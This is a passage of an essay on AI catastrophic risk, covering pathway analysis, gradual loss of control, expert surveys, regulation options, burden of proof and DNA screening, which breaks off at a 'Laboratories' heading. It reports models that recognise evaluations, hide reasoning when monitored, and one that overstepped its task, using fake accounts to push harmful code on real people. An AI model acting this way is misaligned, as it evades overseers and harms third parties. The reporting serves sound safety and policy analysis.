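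Evidence about shared conditions applies even to pathways missing from the list. Vermeer points out that an AI could not finish killing everyone unless it could keep running without people. This is true whatever weapon it uses, so tests of whether machines can maintain a power grid without people are relevant to every route to extinction. They are much less relevant to a mass-casualty event, which an AI could cause while people were still repairing its computers.

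Each year without a new kind of near miss also gave reactor engineers a little more reason to trust their list of accident pathways, because the next year's reactors would be much like the current ones. AI developers mostly lack this reassurance because they replace their models every few months, and a clean record with one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

### Losing control by degrees

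An event tree has to start with an event, but some researchers worry about gradual loss of control, which may not start with one. In this scenario, people hand over work and decisions to AI little by little until they can no longer take them back. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes it as a product of many interacting systems, with no "single defining event". In its example, capable AI comes into wide use, displaces people from their jobs, and leaves them unable to afford basic needs.

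Each step in handing work to AI may look like an improvement to whoever takes it. A company that replaces its accountants with software saves money, and a ministry that lets AI draft its rules gets them sooner. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the argument that people can defend their interests by striking, taking their custom elsewhere or voting because economies and governments need their labour and consent. If AI supplies what people used to supply, these checks may weaken even though nobody has abolished them.

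A gradual loss of human control is hard to fit into a calculation that multiplies attempts by the chance of success, because nobody is attempting to cause it. There may be no single day on which people lose control, and they may recognise the point of no return only after they have passed it. Analysts could instead follow trends, such as whether people could still take over as large a share of the tasks in a hospital system or an army at a week's notice as they could before.

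*Dimensional Characterization* cites the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. A large sale of futures contracts set off further selling by automated trading programs, and American share indices lost almost $1 trillion before rebounding, in less than half an hour. The market had taken years to become dependent on these programs. The crash is a good example of slow change leading to a sudden failure, but it is otherwise a poor match because everyone could see it happen and prices soon recovered.

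The example pathway also leaves a gap between unemployment and mass deaths. Unemployed people would starve in large numbers only if governments failed to support them, and the pathway does not explain why governments would fail. Perhaps they would have lost the means or the motive, but someone would still need to examine that step.

### Long chains and long lists

Some critics object to the way pathway analysts multiply probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, calls one common error the "multiple-stage fallacy". An analyst can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate chance. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. Trump won, although a 50% chance at each stage implied only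 about a 2% chance overall.

Multiplying the probabilities of many stages can easily give too low a total, for several reasons. People forget to assume success at the earlier stages when they estimate the later ones. They are reluctant to give any stage a 95% chance, even when that is accurate. They also overlook ways around a stage. Olvera's estimate, which gives each of seven steps a 50% chance, may have this problem. If the right figure were 80%, the chance of completing all seven would be 21% instead of less than 1%.

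Still, to refute such a calculation, a critic has to show which estimate is too low or which alternative route the analyst missed. Naming a fallacy is not enough, because a chain of any length gives the right answer if every estimate takes proper account of the steps before it. Trump's victory does not settle the matter either, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in 50.

Long lists can mislead in the other direction, by making the total risk look too high. Suppose that people hesitate to give any scenario less than 2%. Ten independent, far-fetched scenarios at 2% each would then imply an 18% chance that at least one happens. Psychologists have found that people often judge an outcome more likely when somebody spells out the different ways it could happen. A pathway analyst can make both errors, because she breaks each pathway into a chain of steps and then lists the pathways.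 She could check for them by asking one group of experts to estimate the parts and another to estimate the whole.

### Turning loss of control into a pathway

A list of pathways leaves out less if it treats loss of control as a pathway like any other. *Dimensional Characterization* does this for both sudden and gradual takeovers. In the sudden version, a superintelligent AI creates biological weapons and builds drones, and the scenario ends in human extinction. The scenario comes from a work of fiction, and the paper acknowledges that some readers will find it unrealistic. Such accounts are rare because people who expect a takeover usually think catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

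Even an unrealistic map can help people decide where to place safeguards. An AI that could not build drones might find a substitute, so the paper puts most safeguards earlier, before a superintelligence exists. For example, developers would halt when their models came close to automating AI research to a dangerous degree. For gradual loss of control, the paper puts safeguards later. People want capable AI for good reasons, so these safeguards have to address how society adopts it and whether people who lose their jobs can still make a living.

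The paper also classifies risks along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI is too competent or not competent enough, and whether one system or many cause the harm. The values listed for these dimensions allow 192 combinations, far more than the paper's six risks cover. An analyst could look for gaps by checking whether any of the uncovered combinations describes a plausible disaster, though many will not.

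This would make her search more orderly, but she still wouldn't know when to stop. The paper maps one scenario for each risk and gives no probabilities, so nobody can use it to work out how much of the total danger it covers.

### Writing the story before estimating the loss

Carpenter and colleagues propose a routine for finding missing scenarios. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". An agency would write a detailed account of one imagined catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how often it might happen and how much damage it would do. The agency would then publish the results and start on another scenario. American insurers already do something similar when they estimate their likely losses from invented attacks supplied by a federal terrorism insurance programme.

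In the mathematical model behind the proposal, the expected yearly loss from a scenario is its frequency multiplied by its average damage. An analyst who never writes scenarios may still notice part of this loss, and her estimate falls short by the rest:

Shortfall = (1 − share noticed) × frequency × average damage.

Suppose a hypothetical catastrophe kills a million people once every 100 years on average, an expected loss of 10,000 deaths a year. An analyst who identifies only 30% of that loss underestimates it by 7,000 deaths a year.

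The advantage of writing scenarios comes partly from the model's assumptions. In their basic treatment of error, Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' mistakes average out to zero, which nobody can check for events that have never happened. They also consider overly anxious underwriters, and find that an exaggerated estimate could lead a regulator to ban something needlessly. Their main safeguard is to keep the scenario writers and the underwriters separate. A writer tries to make a disaster vivid and coherent, but an underwriter with no stake in the story can still estimate its frequency as close to zero.

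The routine would reduce the unknown part of the risk but would not measure it. Writers tend to produce variations on what they already know, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that even a diverse set of teams may miss some scenarios. They also warn that people who have done a lot of this work may become overconfident and underestimate what remains. Their model deliberately leaves out slow changes, so it would miss much of gradual loss of control.

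A deceptive AI might learn which scenarios people had prepared for and do something else. Malicious people might study published scenarios too. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret from deceptive AIs, though this would make it harder for experts to share what they had learned.

The scenarios could be worth writing even if their probability estimates turned out to be poor. To plan a response, the writers have to find a moment when someone could have prevented the disaster by acting differently. That moment is a candidate for a safeguard, like a chokepoint in an ordinary pathway analysis.

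### Asking experts for the size of the risk

Forecasters can also try to estimate the total risk directly. Someone who answers "How likely is an AI catastrophe by 2050?" can allow for routes she cannot name. The 2023 forecasts of AI catastrophe took this approach, and they varied enormously.

Saeri and colleagues, led by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, asked about types of risk instead. Between September and November 2025, they surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 categories. For each category in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and could revise their own over three rounds.

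They did this for two futures, one in which governments and companies carry on as they are and one in which they take practical, cost-effective precautions. The table gives the average chance of a catastrophic outcome for four of the highest-rated categories.

| Category | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
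| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 categories reached a probability of at least 10%. Adding these probabilities gives at least 180%, which is impossible. Treating them as independent gives at least 85%, which is possible but no better justified.

The categories overlap too much for either calculation. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The same disaster could count a third time under competition between developers, which mainly causes other disasters by leading companies to release unsafe systems. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that the outcomes are probably correlated. If we take the averages at face value, that chance is at least 21.5%, the largest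 single figure. It might be hardly any higher if most of the experts had the same few disasters in mind, or it might be much higher.

The word "catastrophic" can also cover harms other than mass deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a 20% risk of AI acquiring dangerous weapons abilities or doing harm on a scale that "could kill millions". But the survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to something such as democracy. An expert who expected a ruinous cyberattack with no deaths could have given the same answer as one who expected a pandemic, so the survey provides no estimate of the chance of mass deaths.

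The figures may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each category, and all 24 categories came out above 5% even with precautions. This may partly reflect people's reluctance to give very low numbers, which inflates the estimates in long lists. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a threshold of about 800 million deaths instead of one million.

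Surveying different experts can produce different results. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, partly to find out whether the few powerful voices dominating the debate represented the field. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". This does not contradict the smaller survey, because a researcher might give little thought to extinction and still expect AI to cause $100 billion of damage.

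### Starting from past cases

A forecaster can use a reference class instead of asking experts. This means choosing a set of past cases that resemble the one in question and counting how often the outcome occurred. When it has never occurred, one traditional starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of an event in the next year at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) after *n* years without one.

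No AI-caused disaster has yet killed a million people. If the record begins with the release of ChatGPT, four years ago, the rule gives a one in six chance (about 17%) of such a disaster in the coming year. If it begins in 1956, when researchers named the field, the chance is one in 72 (1.4%). The twelvefold difference comes entirely from the choice of starting date. The longer record seems a poor guide because today's models are so unlike those of 1956, but four years is too short to support a useful estimate.

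The choice of comparison matters even more for extinction. No earlier invention has killed everyone, so a forecaster who treats AI as one more invention will start with a probability close to zero. A forecaster who treats it as the arrival of a more capable species will start much higher, because such arrivals have often ended badly for the species already there. AI resembles an invention because people build it and can decide how to use it. It also resembles a rival species because it may come to pursue goals of its own. Counting past cases will not settle which resemblance matters. And because no one would be left to record human extinction, its absence from history is less reassuring than it looks.

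Surveys and reference classes can take account of unlisted routes, but they give a government little idea of what to guard. They would be more useful if the same people also did a pathway analysis. Suppose a forecaster puts the total risk at 5%, and her estimates for non-overlapping pathways combine to 2%. She is then allowing about three percentage points for routes not on her list. If a second forecaster also gives 2% for the pathways but 20% for the total, the two disagree about the unlisted routes, and more research on listed ones, such as laboratories or missiles, will not resolve the disagreement.

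## What does governing AI as a whole involve, and what can it show?

A forecaster who thinks most of the danger lies outside her list of pathways will see little use in guarding each listed pathway separately. She will want rules that work for any pathway. Lawmakers must still decide what those rules apply to, and they have several options.

| Target | Who has duties | What triggers them | How someone might avoid them |
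|---|---|---|---|
| A use | Anyone who uses AI for a listed purpose | The purpose, such as deciding on loans | Describe the purpose differently, or use AI secretly |
| A model | Its developer | A dangerous ability | Avoid testing for it |
| A training run | Whoever carries it out | The amount of computing | Use more efficient methods |
| A developer | Large AI companies | Yearly spending on AI research | Split the spending among subsidiaries |
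| Development itself | Everyone who builds advanced AI | Starting the work | Work secretly, or in another country |

### Uses and models

People who favour regulating uses point out that a model harms nobody until someone uses it or it acts on its own. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that American law already covers fraud, hacking and theft of intellectual property. He says governments should enforce those laws when AI is involved and write narrow new ones where they fall short. Defining a use also gives engineers a standard to test against, as Khlaaf and Myers West want. For example, an air force can limit how often a missile-warning system may raise a false alarm, then measure whether the system meets that limit.

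Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect such rules to burden far more people than supporters think. They examine HB 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. Because it also covered the small decisions leading up to a final one, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the site's algorithm.

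Rules on use also come too late for some dangers. If training has produced a model that deceives people, its users will seldom be able to detect the fault and may be the ones deceived. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons will also hardly deter someone who is prepared to kill thousands, since making such weapons is already a crime. Rules on use work best when the user is an organisation that obeys the law, such as a hospital or a nuclear command.

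A rule about models applies to developers before anyone uses the model. But a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation, because how dangerous it is depends on much besides the model itself. Developers connect models to other software and to one another, and they can give the same model more computing power for each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with two models, one that can act on its own for long periods but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker one that has that knowledge. A regulator who tested them separately might pass both and miss what they could do together. Other risks have nothing to do with a model's properties, such as a spy stealing secret training methods.

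This shows that testing a model is not enough, rather than that it is useless, since one test can still cover several routes.

A lawmaker could make a dangerous ability itself the trigger for a developer's duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would reward ignorance, since a developer who never looks for such an ability will not find one and so will have no duties.

### What computing thresholds miss

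Training compute, the number of calculations that go into making a model, avoids this problem because finding it doesn't require testing the model. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Developers of models above it would have had to submit plans for preventing "critical harms", including mass casualties and more than $500 million in damage. An amendment later added a minimum training cost of $100 million, so that the rules would not spread to ordinary models as computing became cheaper.

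Supporters of the bill chose 10²⁶ calculations as a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4, though no research had found that models become dangerous at that point. This approach made sense while developers improved their models mainly by enlarging the initial training run, which took about 99% of the computing.

That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before replying. The training used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produced a model's successful answers. o1 did much better than other leading models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller model that outperformed many leading models at programming and almost certainly fell below California's threshold.

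Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable with relatively little compute. Models trained this way also do better when they run longer before answering, but a training compute threshold doesn't count that computing because it happens after training. A developer can reduce training compute further by training a small model on the answers of a large one.

People can disagree about which calculations count toward the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ calculations for the initial run and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.5 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. It also uses 10²⁵ calculations to have another model write practice problems. If the law counts these, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the developer has to comply. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about training runs that fail and restart, and about models that keep learning after release.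 Two states could answer these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

A threshold still has one advantage over any test because a regulator can apply it before the model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expected the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold that lawmakers set in 2025. But many weaker models would then exceed it too, so regulators would have to spread their attention across all of them or keep raising the threshold.

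### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead make the rules depend on the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI. They estimate that between five and ten American firms work at the frontier. A regulator can track so few companies much more easily than it can classify their models.

They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's procedures fail. Regulators therefore supervise the bank itself, whereas they can assess each drug as a product because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. Like a bank, an AI company keeps changing its models and the systems around them, and a fault in one model or system can spread to others. For example, a company might use a model with bad goals to train its successor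 or to monitor the company's own security.

Developer-based rules also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. A company might adjust a model every week, and requiring a full report each time would be unworkable. Instead, the company could report at regular intervals and before any decision likely to produce a large gain in ability, whether or not it called the result a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, mentioning options that range from public disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face.

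A company might try to escape the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but banking law already has tests for companies under common control, and with so few firms at the frontier, this would be easy to spot. A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities spread. If a cheap model could one day help someone make a biological weapon, rules for the biggest spenders would miss many of the people able to build or run one, especially if the model were open-weight. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They think strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between governments, so they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. For biological weapons, this would mean focusing again on the later steps of the pathway, such as the DNA order.

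Their case is more convincing for dangers that begin inside a large company. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A model that does this work might never be released, in which case a rule about the company's activities would cover it but a rule about public release would not.

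### Stopping development

Some people see the same figures as a reason to regulate AI development itself. GovAI warns that AI systems able to do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Legislators and safety researchers would then have far less time to respond to each new generation of models.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that capped training runs at 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the Californian threshold. Governments would gather large clusters of AI chips where inspectors could monitor them.

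They would also restrict research that makes AI more powerful or cheaper to train, because better methods would otherwise eventually let someone build a dangerous model under the cap. This restriction would require governments to police ideas as well as machines. The institute accepts such drastic measures because it thinks nobody knows how to give a superintelligence safe goals and nobody could list the routes by which it might kill people. If both claims are true, the only dependable safeguard is not to build one.

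In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress with a similar aim. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

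Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes supporters of the bill who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but describes it as unlikely to pass Congress.

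The bill also bans any system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, which include automating or greatly accelerating AI research, deceiving people, modifying its own functions, and helping design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this would cover current models, since the sponsors' own press release describes them as able to hack into computers and automate research. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. But the objection seems right about the leading models, because one trait is enough and the ban extends to possessing such a system. Casar later called a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

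One of the most sweeping AI bills yet would require some pathway analysis, because one of the traits it bans concerns weapons. To enforce that ban, someone would have to decide how much uplift is too much and run trials able to detect that amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that the bill could also discourage testing, because a company that tested for a banned trait and found one would have produced evidence against itself. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This might make companies less likely to avoid testing, since a court could well consider it reckless not to test.

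### What would a halt cost, and would it hold?

A pause would only delay the benefits that Vermeer wants to protect, but some people who might have lived would die during the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that further progress in AI would save a million lives a year. A five-year pause would then lead to five million deaths, equal to about 0.06% of the 8.3 billion people alive today. Counting only people alive today, the pause would save more lives than were lost to the delay if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. If the danger were instead a disaster that killed ten million people, the pause would have to cut its chance by more than 50 percentage points.

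The case for a halt therefore depends heavily on the risk of extinction, or something close to it. Screening DNA orders requires giving up far less, so it can be worthwhile even if extinction is impossible. A permanent ban is also harder to defend than a pause, because it gives up the benefits of superintelligence forever unless a later government repeals it.

Each government would need to know that the others were complying. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, but they cannot easily discover a better algorithm on a researcher's laptop. As algorithms improve, anyone who cheats needs fewer chips and can hide them more easily. The low cap in the draft treaty partly addresses this, because a cheater would start far from superintelligence and inspectors would have more chances to notice. How much time the cap would give them depends on how quickly secret research could advance.

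Raus doubts that China would obey a ban. He argues that American companies would stop improving the models they need for cyberdefence while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek carried on. Roll Call reports that President Trump told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill instructs the government to seek such an agreement and to use export controls, but the domestic pause does not depend on reaching one.

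Soares would reply that no country gains by being first to build something that kills everyone, so each has its own reason to stop. This argument works only if both governments believe it. A government that puts the danger at one in a thousand and sees a chance of lasting dominance will probably continue, which gives its rival less reason to stop.

Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that the dangers deserve serious attention, but objects to letting a cabinet-level agency decide which advanced systems may proceed, out of concern that politics would influence those decisions. Sanders counters, in a press release that appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that without the law a handful of chief executives write their own rules.

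That reply shows that power is already concentrated, but not that a government would use it better. The bill provides for a board of independent experts that can only advise. Lawmakers could answer more of the objection by letting companies appeal to the courts and by making the agency's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

### Who has to prove what?

All of these rules need a default for cases in which the evidence is unclear. Under a rule for a single pathway, the regulator usually has to show that something is dangerous before it can act. For example, it must show that unscreened DNA orders are dangerous before it can require companies to screen them. Licensing instead requires the developer to show that a model is safe, so the model stays off the market if nobody can show whether it is safe or dangerous. The Sanders–Casar bill takes this approach, since developers would need the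 new department's approval before public deployment.

A law can regulate whole models and still leave the burden of proof with the government. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

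The Active Site trial shows how much the burden of proof matters, because it could not rule out either a doubling of beginners' success rate or no effect at all. A government with only that evidence could not have met the test in Anthropic's draft, so the models would have stayed on sale. But if a licensing law had required developers to prove that their models did not double a beginner's chances, the developers could not have done so with the same evidence, and the models would have been kept off the market.

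The word "imminent" makes the government's task especially hard, because a court might not accept that a disaster is imminent until there is little time left to prevent it. Under such a law, the government could easily act too late, as Soares fears. Under licensing, the more likely mistake is to keep a useful model from the public because its developer cannot prove that something will never happen.

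The developer also has the training records, the test results and the staff who understand them, so it can usually produce evidence more easily than a government can. Even someone who thinks the risk is small therefore has good reason to put part of the burden on developers. A law could require them to disclose what they know and still leave the government to prove its case.

### What could show that a general-purpose model is safe?

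The easiest way for a developer to show that a model won't cause a particular harm is to show that it is too weak to do so. If experts who try hard to get useful help from the model all fail, beginners will probably fail too. But this argument stops working as models improve, and it already fails for the leading models in much of hacking and text-based biology. The developer must then show either that its safeguards would hold against a determined user or a misbehaving model, or that the model would not attempt the harm.

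Tests can support both claims, but they are poor at ruling out rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million tasks, a developer needs about three million tasks in a row without a failure. Those tasks must also resemble what users will ask, which is hard to arrange for a product with so many uses. Even at that failure rate, a service that handled a billion tasks a day could fail 1,000 times a day.

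Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that no model is safe in itself, because safety depends on the systems around it and on continuous monitoring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that developers cannot yet guarantee that their AI agents will always behave as intended. It also finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening.

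Another difficulty is that a model may behave differently in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when researchers told them a monitor was watching.

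Suppose a developer runs a test 1,000 times and the model behaves well every time. Ordinarily, the developer could be 95% confident that the model would misbehave in less than 0.3% of similar cases. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. From those 40 runs, the developer could be 95% confident only that it would misbehave in less than about 7% of such cases.

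This calculation assumes that good behaviour is no evidence when a model suspects a test. That may be too pessimistic, since a model can consider the possibility of a test and reject it, or believe it is being tested and behave as it would anywhere else. But the other 40 runs may not be fully reliable either, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

Evaluators need to know how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or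 worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

Models can also behave worse because they think a situation is artificial. In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it pressed a real developer to approve harmful code.

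*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the incident for AISI. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models recognised the evaluation.

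Evaluation awareness therefore weakens evidence of safety more than evidence of danger. A model that attacks someone in a test has shown that it can do so and sometimes will, but one that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised the test. A government that has to prove danger can still rely on bad results, while a developer that has to prove safety depends on the less reliable good ones. A licensing law that accepted a clean test record as proof of safety would rely on evidence that becomes less informative as models get better at recognising tests.

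This problem affects records of ordinary use less, because most of the tasks are real. But a regulator has to decide whether to allow a model's release before the public has used it. A developer could gather some of this evidence earlier by closely monitoring its own staff's use of the model. That use carries risks too, particularly if the model is helping to build its successor, so the rules would have to cover what companies do with their models before release.

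## Which is easier to control, the pathway or the AI?

It is unclear whether a law licensing AI models would be easier to enforce than a law on synthetic DNA. The AI law would cover a handful of leading developers, but regulators would struggle to tell whether their products were safe. The DNA law would cover hundreds of companies, but each could check orders against a list of dangerous sequences before shipping them.

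Six questions help to compare such controls. How many sites or firms must regulators watch? Can they see the activity they want to stop? How much legitimate work does the control slow down? How quickly must someone act? Which actors escape it? Does it still work if an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company can refuse their questions?

The table applies these questions to five controls. Most of the entries are rough judgements.

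| Control | Sites or firms to watch | Visibility | Legitimate work affected | Time to act | Who escapes | Still works against open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Over 700 suppliers, plus benchtop machines | Good where suppliers screen | A few delayed orders | Days, before shipping | Customers of lax suppliers; states | Yes, if the screener recognises the danger |
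| Laboratory access | Many thousands of laboratories | Poor outside registered or publicly funded ones | Much of biology | Weeks or months | Private laboratories; states | Yes |
| Nuclear material | About 1,300 facilities and other locations | Good at declared sites | Little outside the nuclear industry | About a month for the most sensitive material | Nuclear-armed states; secret plants | Yes |
| Advanced chips | A few manufacturers, then many data centres | Good for factories and large clusters | Much of AI computing | Months, during training | Smugglers; people who rent chips abroad | Only before release |
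| Access to models | A few leading developers | Good while the developer hosts the model | Ordinary use of AI | Seconds | Anyone with a capable open-weight model | No |

Controls on DNA, laboratories and nuclear material address particular pathways, while controls on chips and models are ways to govern AI as a whole. But chips are more like uranium than like models, because chips and uranium both come from a few expensive plants and can't be copied like a computer file. For enforcement, whether the thing being controlled is a scarce object or copyable information probably matters more than whether it belongs to a pathway or to AI.

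### DNA orders

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls DNA suppliers one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge on a computer and the ability to use it. Suppliers have time to investigate a suspicious order because the customer can't misuse the DNA until it arrives.

Screening coverage is poor among nucleic acid suppliers. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. ChinaTalk puts China's share of suppliers at about 34%, or roughly 240 companies if both figures are right. Rules that cover only American suppliers would therefore leave a buyer many others to try.

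On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that will require anyone with federal funding for the life sciences to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, describes the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Certified suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of the genetic code), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, will have to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Researchers and institutions that violate the policy can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

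Privately funded laboratories can still buy from any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. President Trump's order of May 2025, which led to the new policy, was meant to extend screening to this research, but the policy only encourages such screening. A university biologist has reason to comply because a grant and a career are at stake, but an attacker can avoid the requirement by not taking federal money.

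*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports what American specialists told the journal Science about new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which must approve the screening systems, would get enough money to approve them in time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worried that an attacker could divide an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that many older benchtop machines will stay in use and that biologists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

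Even an ambitious programme would leave gaps. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. The targets are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those would catch a particular order, 28% of all suppliers would miss it. An attacker who knew which suppliers these were would succeed every time, but one who had to guess would have a 72% chance of exposing himself with his first order, provided that suppliers report what they catch.

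For this reason, the targets also include keeping attackers unsure which suppliers would let an order through. This complicates enforcement, because publicly naming lax suppliers might shame them into screening but would also tell attackers which suppliers to use.

The burden on legitimate customers looks bearable. Suppose that suppliers receive a million orders a year, one of them malicious, and that screening wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. They would investigate about 10,000 innocent customers to find one attacker, an average of 14 a year for each of 700 suppliers. Large suppliers would have many more and would have to pay staff who can judge an unfamiliar experiment.

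### Laboratories

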